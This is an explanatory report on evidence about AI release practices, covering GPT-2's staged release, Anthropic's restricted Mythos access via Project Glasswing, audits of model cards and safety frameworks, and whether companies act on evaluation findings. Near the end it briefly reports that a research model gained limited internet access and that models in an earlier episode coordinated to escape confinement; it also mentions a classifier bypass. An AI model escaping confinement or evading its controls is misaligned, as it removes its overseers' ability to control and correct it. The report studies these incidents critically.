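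| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Solaiman and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found no direct misuse, but they did find some discussion of it and a few explicit plans. The people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers thought media attention had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warnings may have created some of the interest in misusing the model. They acknowledged that they couldn't see what skilled groups, such as state-backed hackers, were doing.

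By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large, but nobody had publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2. By November, other developers had released larger models, so the last part of the delay can't have kept the capability from attackers. OpenAI still kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

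OpenAI used the time to prepare defences. In May it published samples from all four versions to help others build detectors for machine-written text. By November, its own detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text. But OpenAI had said in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate, so by OpenAI's own standard this defence wasn't ready when the full model came out.

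There is less evidence that early users revealed problems before the wider release. OpenAI said it released the larger versions because it had seen minimal evidence of misuse, people had found benefits, and it had learned from its research partners and from discussions about publication norms. It did not cite any problem that early users had found and it had then fixed. The survey also made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest version, because respondents found that version's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's. That comparison is a reasonable way to judge the last release, but small increases in credibility over several releases can add up to a large one.

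The lack of observed misuse during the nine months before GPT-2's full release can't show whether the delay worked. Suppose the chance of seeing no misuse in that period was 90% if GPT-2 was dangerous and the delay worked, and 95% if GPT-2 was harmless. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so seeing no misuse barely favours either explanation. Seeing none after the full release wouldn't have settled the question either, because supporters could have credited the preparation done during the delay. The lack of observed misuse before the full release is better evidence for a narrower claim, that unskilled people were not about to turn the smaller versions into working tools for abuse.

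### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 7 April that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the programme had about 50 initial partners and that Anthropic expanded it in June.

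The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but its classifiers pass cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 without those safeguards, so the restriction on the model's hacking abilities continued after the general release.

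In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' work because, as Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, companies often fix flaws in their own software without announcing them.

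Anthropic's scans of open-source software are easier to follow. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's counts for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reports sent to projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects involved | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

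Many of the reports were recent, and software projects conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public. But the people who maintain these projects were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, 63% of the reports had gone to them without an independent check. Cornelißen describes how the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spent hours checking five "confirmed" flaws from Mythos and found that only one was real, with low severity.

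*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical outside count by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, puts the number of fixes at 217. Cornelißen traces this figure to entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 also includes fixes that maintainers released without updating Anthropic. So 629 is probably the better count of patches, although a patch protects only the users who install it.

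VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it could credit to Anthropic, and it doubts that the rest are much use to attackers. As with GPT-2, this evidence is ambiguous, because we would expect few attacks if the flaws were unimportant but also if defenders fixed them in time. Comparing these flaws with similar ones that other researchers found would help, but VulnCheck doesn't do this.

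We also can't credit all 629 patches to the restriction. Anthropic's count includes flaws found by other Claude models, and VulnCheck noticed that some patches predated Anthropic's reports. Companies also used Claude Opus 4.7, which is publicly available, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were faster than the open-source projects mostly because they were fixing their own code. Anthropic doesn't say how serious these vulnerabilities were, but much of the work didn't need a restricted model.

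Epoch AI, a research group, found that 21 major organisations reported more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June as in any month before the Mythos announcement. Epoch thinks better tools almost certainly account for some of the increase, but greater interest in looking for bugs may too. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities is also only an indirect measure of security, since a rising count can mean that software is getting safer or that people are discovering how unsafe it already was.

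Members of a private online chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from earlier leaks. They reportedly hadn't used it for cyberattacks, but they still had access more than two weeks later. A company can at least cut off access to a model it hosts. When Stability AI tried to stage the release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the model itself leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

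The restricted stage also did little to test the safeguards for the public release. Glasswing partners used Mythos to find vulnerabilities, work that Fable 5's classifiers block. Anthropic tested the classifiers separately, and more than 1,000 hours of attacks in a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak. But Amazon found a bypass, and the US export controls that followed took effect three days after the launch. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including defenders using Mythos 5, until 1 July.

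### Wider access at OpenAI

OpenAI chose to give more people access and verify their identities. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April the company released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It also gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI later used the same Trusted Access programme for GPT-5.5, whose classifiers block fewer requests from approved defenders.

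OpenAI announced this expansion a week after Anthropic launched Glasswing, so the two programmes could offer a rough comparison of narrow and wide access if both companies counted fixes and misuse the same way. The models and users would still differ. OpenAI's announcements are process evidence because they describe who can get access and what the model will do for them.

### How much time a delay can buy

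Restricting a model, like safeguarding it, gains little more time once an open-weight model catches up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reported that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

AISI based the shorter end of the range on 70 separate tasks, where GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June, performed about as well as closed models from February. The longer end comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI has less confidence in the network results because they come from fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be a little smaller.

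Later estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October. For general capability, Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged only four months since January 2026. A company planning a delay should therefore use the estimate for the danger it is worried about.

If open models had kept to their usual lag of four to seven months, they would have caught up with Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026, counting from its announcement. At the end of that period, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, so the head start would have run out with most of them unpatched. But AISI warns that past gaps don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both models made this jump in April, which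 also shows how little control one company has over the length of a delay.

Publishing a fix can help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker who can do that doesn't need to find the flaw first, so the deadline that matters is when users install the update.

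### The costs of restricting access

Restrictions can slow outside research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it reversed the policy a day after the launch. A hidden limit is particularly bad for research because someone may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best.

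Another complaint is that large companies get protection first. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic had no clear timeline for giving more vetted users access to Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic replies that its partners maintain software that billions of people rely on, so their fixes protect many others. That is a good reason to start with those companies, but those fixes don't help a small firm secure its own code.

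*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. The same fear could influence partners' praise for Mythos, since Anthropic decides who can use it.

Wider access has its own risks. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Supporters of open models think defenders gain more from having the tools themselves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster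 than a hospital can.

Critics also suspect that restrictions are publicity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing" a week after his company announced restricted cyber tools. In 2019, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, praised OpenAI's careful release of GPT-2 but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to start creating them.

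The independent developer Simon Willison defended Anthropic's decision on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), because he thought the software industry needed time to prepare. A company can benefit from the attention and still be right about the danger. Tests by the UK AISI offer some independent support for the danger, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

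### What a single release can support

A single release can show that something is possible. GPT-2 showed that a company could withhold a model for nine months and that others could replicate it in about six months. The leak of Mythos Preview showed that outsiders can get access even when a company chooses its partners carefully. Mozilla's fixes showed that defenders could use early access to repair many real flaws quickly.

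To show that the delay prevented attacks, researchers also need to estimate what would have happened without it. For future releases, they could make that estimate if defenders got access in stages, in random order. For past releases, they could check how often other people independently found the same flaws, to estimate roughly how many flaws attackers might have found.

Anthropic's ledger doesn't yet provide a reliable rate. VulnCheck counted two duplicate findings in September and 1,670 in November, and suggests that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. That probably explains some of the duplicates, but the count may also have jumped because Anthropic had only just updated its records. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know who first found each duplicate and when.

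## What audits of model cards and safety frameworks measure

Most of what outsiders know about a company's testing and safeguards comes from documents the company wrote. Researchers have repeatedly checked these documents against lists of what they should contain, but few have studied how the documents affect their readers.

### Adding cards to 42 models

The closest thing to a measured effect comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 models there in November 2022 and tracked the downloads. The models ranked among the site's 5,000 most downloaded, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the new cards, which averaged nearly 600 words and took about 40 minutes each.

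As a control group, the researchers randomly picked 92 other models that met the same conditions and left their cards unchanged. They averaged weekly downloads over the three weeks before the new cards went up and the three weeks after. They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the percentage change in the control group from the change in the group with new cards. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the growth of the website. It assumes that downloads in both groups would have changed at the same rate without the new cards.

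The cards were posted in two batches, a week apart. The table gives the change in downloads, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

| Batch | Models with new cards | Change with new cards | Change in control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% (0.5% to 4.4%) |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) | Not significant (p = 0.30) |

In the first batch, the difference between the groups was only −0.2 percentage points. In the second, downloads grew significantly more with the new cards than without them (p = 0.01). Liang and colleagues analysed the batches separately, and a combined figure would depend heavily on the method. Downloads of the 42 models rose by about 12% if every model counts equally, but by only about 3% if each batch is weighted by the precision of its result. Neither figure subtracts the change in the control group.

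Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. Chance is at least as good an explanation, since a few models can easily sway the average of a group of 16. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the control models were online over the same holiday. They call for larger, randomised studies.

Even a clear rise in downloads wouldn't show that model cards make anyone safer. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the cards partly to keep models out of unsuitable settings, so a card that worked might lower downloads. If a hospital read that a model was unsuitable for diagnosis and chose another, this study would record a lost download. Downloads also don't show whether anyone read the card or how they then used the model.

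*Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular on Hugging Face, has a similar limitation. It links popularity to documentation features that help people understand a model, try it, find related work or code, and cite it. Its measures can't distinguish a card that explains the model's risks from one that is merely long. A separate keyword check found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. The check didn't include unpopular cards, so it can't show whether such material attracts users or puts them off.

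### What readers do with a card

No experiment seems to have tested whether reading a frontier model's card leads people to choose a different model or use one more safely. Existing experiments mostly measure how easily people can use a document and whether they like it.

*Interactive Model Cards* (2022) reports interviews about standard cards and a version that readers could explore. One person said standard cards looked more like summaries of academic papers than general introductions to a model. Another wondered "how many people are going to read through all this in advance" when busy at work. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) reports that the 2022 study also had 20 non-expert analysts try the interactive version.

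In the pilot study for *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), practitioners compared the original documentation of three language models with a reorganised version. They preferred the reorganised version for all three, but the paper warns against treating this preference as definitive evidence that the reorganised version would improve their work.

*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) comes closer to measuring understanding. Its 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. They wrote emails about an AI system using either a short card on its risks and benefits or a full report. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster on average and wrote better emails. This is useful evidence for short documents over long ones, and model cards for frontier models have grown very long. But every participant had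 a document, so the experiment can't show how much either one helps compared with none. Some participants also found the card too simple for complex decisions.

The most relevant trial on behaviour tested warning labels, not model cards. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,610 people used a flattering AI system with either no label or one of three increasingly severe labels. The mildest label, which only disclosed that the system was an AI, made no detectable difference. The other two slightly lowered people's trust in the system and their stated likelihood of returning to it, but most of these effects were below 0.15 standard deviations, the researchers' pre-specified smallest effect of interest. The labels had little effect on how much the system's advice influenced people.

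A model card could work better than a label, because it contains more detail and some of its readers are engineers choosing a model for a product, or worse, because people have to look for it. The fact that readers value a warning doesn't show that it changes their behaviour. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) found that participants valued labels for AI systems, but it recruited them through social media, which probably attracted people already interested in labelling. The paper calls for larger studies and tests in real settings.

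### What companies disclose

Liang and colleagues used keywords to check which sections appeared in 32,111 Hugging Face model cards. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, checked a smaller set of cards by hand against the original proposal. They found that most development teams failed to provide meaningful and comprehensive documentation, with especially limited information about data collection, the meaning of test statistics and concrete ethical measures. They also built a tool that prompts people to fill in missing parts while developing a model. In a laboratory study with 16 data scientists, participants thought more carefully about ethics when they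 had the tool. This result concerns the people who write cards and doesn't show that readers would act differently.

Most models on Hugging Face are far from the frontier. The main audit of large AI companies is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and several other universities. The index scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering training data, computing power, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

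The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the index also changed, so companies didn't necessarily become a third less open. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers revised the indicators for the first time and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added four low-scoring companies: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the fall. Five companies from the 2024 edition are also missing from the 2025 one, which makes the averages harder to compare.

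The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score much higher, so some of that drop may reflect less effort on the index rather than new secrecy. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 even though it submitted a report in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

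Some of the decline was certainly real, regardless of how the indicators were worded. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use the models and the models' effects after release. They usually published test results for capabilities and risks, but often gave little detail about their methods. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, even though a model may score well simply because it saw the answers in training. The 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

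*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a more specialised standard for how companies report tests for chemical and biological risks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under the standard, companies should report, for example, how many questions a test contained, which safeguards were active, how human experts scored and what result would have changed the company's conclusion. It rates the reporting of a test, not the quality of the test itself.

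*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard. Two of them usually scored each test independently. All three then settled disagreements and invited the companies to respond.

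Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any. No report included an example question, fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. Counting criteria met only in part, Gemini's report met at most five of the 19 applicable criteria for any single test, OpenAI's met at most 11 of 20, and Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23.

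Some omissions could change how a reader interprets a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the VCT virology benchmark in which the model picks one answer. On a harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement the easier version didn't show. OpenAI disclosed which version it used but didn't explain how that choice might affect the comparison. The benchmark's creators recommend the harder version, but they published that recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out.

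Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini did better than the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the others. The experts took a harder version of the VCT than Gemini did, so the comparison on that test favours Gemini.

The researchers chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so other companies' reports were probably worse. The reports date from spring 2025, so they may be a poor guide to current practice. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

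### What companies promise

Other audits score promises about future conduct. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, reduces risks and assigns responsibility. Each company received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and two researchers reviewed the initial scores.

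Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best company score on each criterion would get 51%, which suggests that many companies could improve by copying one another. No company earned the other 49% of the available marks. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

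Almost none of the twelve companies described a way to look for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed. All scored under 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven had nothing on internal audits, and only Anthropic documented a position resembling an executive risk officer. The frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken its promise.

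SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether it scored G42 too generously.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined less detailed promises. Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the US government, on subjects including red-teaming, sharing information and reporting vulnerabilities. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple 13%, and the average was 53%.

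Companies scored an average of only 17% on protecting model weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy of a model. Eleven companies scored zero. But companies may have good security reasons to keep these protections secret, and seven of the eight commitments didn't require public reporting. Some of the companies do little model development themselves. Apple didn't sign until July 2024, so it had five months to publish evidence before the deadline. A zero could therefore mean that a company had no protection, had disclosed none, or had signed a commitment that hardly applied to it.

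The scores also don't measure what the commitments achieved. A company that used red teams before signing could earn the same score as one that started because it signed. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to include public reporting that would help distinguish these cases.

The most recent of these audits is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

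For safety frameworks alone, the same experts gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. This ranking is close to SaferAI's, but the two audits aren't independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. SaferAI also updated its ratings in July 2026. The 2025 scores don't reflect the new framework Anthropic published in February 2026.

The institute's overall grades draw on benchmark results and reported incidents as well as documents, so they are only partly process evidence. But each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of a company's grade came from its conduct rather than its documents.

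### Better documents without better conduct

A complete document is process evidence, because it shows that a company wrote something down and perhaps that it ran a test. Documentation can improve without any change to the model. In the Hugging Face study, 42 models went from little or no documentation to detailed cards, while the models stayed the same. An audit that counted sections would have recorded a large improvement after about 40 minutes of work per model.

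Large companies can raise their scores in the same way. The average score on the transparency index rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to information companies published in their reports to the index. Several companies clarified that they hadn't used human labour to create training data, which was useful to know but didn't require them to change how they worked.

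A company can also fail to do what its documents say, even if those documents score well. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. They acknowledge that their method could reward a company for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model. They suggest that bringing typical frameworks up to the best existing practices could make AI substantially safer. This assumes that better frameworks correlate with lower risk, which nobody appears to have tested.

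Scores also depend on what auditors decide to count. OpenAI got 83% for its White House commitments but 33% for its safety framework. IBM came first on the transparency index but scored zero for its commitment to protect model weights. SaferAI gave Meta's framework 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. These differences make a single score a poor summary of how safely a company behaves, though they don't show that any of the audits is wrong.

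Supporters of disclosure reply that outsiders can't check claims a company never published. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients kept taking it. They also argue that detailed reports let other researchers find mistakes and repeat tests. For sensitive details, they recommend that companies show the full material to an independent organisation and publish the organisation's statement.

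The Claude 2 model card left out one count, so outsiders couldn't calculate how often responses were harmful. Publishing promises can let outsiders see when a company backs away from them. The experts on the institute's panel could criticise Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause development because those pledges had been public.

Disclosure makes it possible to check companies' claims, but most of these audits don't check them. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Total scores would be more informative if auditors separated details that outsiders can test, such as the model version and the number of attempts, from general statements that a company takes a risk seriously.

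California law may give companies a stronger reason to keep their promises. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could also encourage vaguer frameworks, since it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to "consider" something.

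## Whether findings change decisions, and what rests on convention

A company can test a model thoroughly, describe the test well and still do what it had already planned. One way to judge whether a test was useful is to ask whether a different result would have changed what the company did. If it would have launched the same model with the same safeguards on the same day whatever the red team found, the test did little to make that launch safer.

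### What a test is worth if nobody acts on it

An invented example shows how much a test's value depends on the company's response to it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Releasing a flawed model causes 100 units of harm, and delaying any model for repairs causes 20. Without a test, the company's best choice is to release the model, which gives an expected harm of 10 units. Now suppose a test catches 80% of flawed models and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound ones, so 17% of all tests raise an alarm. If the company makes repairs after every alarm, the expected harm is 3.4 units from repair delays and 2 units from missed flaws. The total is 5.4 units, which is 4.6 fewer than without the test.

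If the company acts on only a fraction q of alarms, the saving falls to 4.6q. At q = 0.1, the test saves 0.46 units. Even a perfect test, which would save 8 units if the company always acted on it, would save only 0.8. A company that ignores most alarms would therefore gain more by responding to them than by buying a better test. *Audit Cards* (2025) similarly says that audits work only if the evaluations behind them are technically rigorous and feed into decisions.

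Outsiders see only the result that occurred, so they can rarely check what a different result would have led to. The best substitute is a commitment, made before the test, about what each result would trigger. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's aim to link each dangerous capability to a set of evaluations and "clearly define in advance" which results would cross the threshold. Companies seldom do this in public. None of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues checked stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

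A test can also be useful without changing any launch decision. Developers who know that outsiders will examine a model may fix problems beforehand. UK AISI counts this incentive among the main benefits of independent evaluation. The effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it, and it probably weakens once developers learn that a bad result has no consequences.

### The Belfer Center study

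The most systematic evidence on how companies respond to findings is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* from Harvard's Belfer Center, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

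They classified 211 of these as adverse. To qualify, a finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of the findings they assessed, 179 also met their preset criteria for significant risk. They found a specific and proportionate public response from the company to 25 of those 179, and none to the other 154 (86.0%).

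A response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. For example, FAR.AI warned about models that would try to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation. Newer models did this far less often, but the change wouldn't meet the definition unless the companies publicly linked it to the warning.

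Companies can have good reasons to stay silent. Describing a new safeguard may help attackers get around it, and confidentiality agreements may cover the details. A developer might also fix the problem in its next model instead of the one the evaluator tested. The findings from August 2026 were less than four months old when the study appeared, which is little time for a fix that requires retraining. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%, and we can't tell from public records which figure is closer.

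The 14% could also exaggerate the influence of evaluators. A company may credit an outside report for a change that its own staff had already planned, and announcing a mitigation doesn't prove that it worked. Many of the findings are probably related, since the average report contained about two and a half, and a company that ignores one finding in a report may well ignore the rest. The percentage describes these 179 findings and shouldn't be taken as the chance that a company will act on the next one.

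The researchers also documented little response from governments, with some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) and binding action in only one case. They compared evaluation organisations with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal mechanisms for companies to respond to findings, fix problems and let others verify the fixes. They conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. That is a serious problem for someone deciding how far to trust a company, even if the company fixes everything in private.

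### What triggered five decisions

Individual decisions allow a closer look, because companies sometimes explain what prompted them.

| Date | Decision | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic tightened protections for Claude Opus 4 | Tests before release |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally | A policy revision |
| July 2026 | OpenAI reported pausing access to a long-running model | Failures during internal use |
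| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model gained limited internet access |
| November 2026 | Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below its higher biology threshold | Assessment for a release |

The Opus 4 decision is the best evidence here that a test result affected what a company did. Anthropic hadn't established that the model crossed its threshold for dangerous help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it added the protections as a precaution. After similar tests, it launched Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time without them. Opus 4 had shown more uplift than Sonnet 4 in trials of planning biological attacks. But Opus 4 was also the more capable model, so Anthropic might have protected it more heavily regardless of the results.

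The November 2026 judgement that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold is harder to interpret. That threshold concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic already treated the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns weapons that already exist. The judgement meant that Anthropic didn't need to add the protections attached to the higher threshold. A test run only as a ritual could produce that outcome, but so could a sound test of a model that isn't dangerous enough to cross the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed with Anthropic's judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

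OpenAI's two pauses followed incidents instead of scheduled tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. The other pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and began after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access.

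Companies have said less about what would justify ending a pause. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticises OpenAI's restructuring, examined an earlier episode in which models had coordinated to escape their confinement. It questions, among other decisions, how quickly OpenAI resumed training and evaluating the same models after only partly fixing the problem. It argues that OpenAI's controlling nonprofit must answer for such choices because the restructuring agreements left it in charge of safety and security decisions.

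In February, Anthropic revised its safety framework and removed promises to pause unilaterally. It did so because it reasoned that a pause would achieve little if competitors carried on, not because it had found that its models were safer than it had thought. That reasoning may be right, but the same test result that would once have obliged Anthropic to stop might no longer do so.

This list can't show whether tests or incidents change more decisions because incidents attract attention, while a fix after a routine test may appear only as a line in a system card or go unreported. Some tests also changed little. None of the six red-teaming exercises described in the 2024 paper that warned of "security theater" led a company to withhold its model.

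### What outside evaluators can see

Developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and found that 68% (about 353) were internal. The same few outside organisations evaluated models from several developers, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Philanthropic, corporate and government money came from a small set of recurring sources. The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, and it counts a five-minute benchmark the same as a month of expert testing.

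Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that third-party assessments can help confirm safety claims, make the methods more independent and supply missing expertise. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds that these assessments protect against blind spots. But an outside assessor's conclusion can depend heavily on what the company provides.

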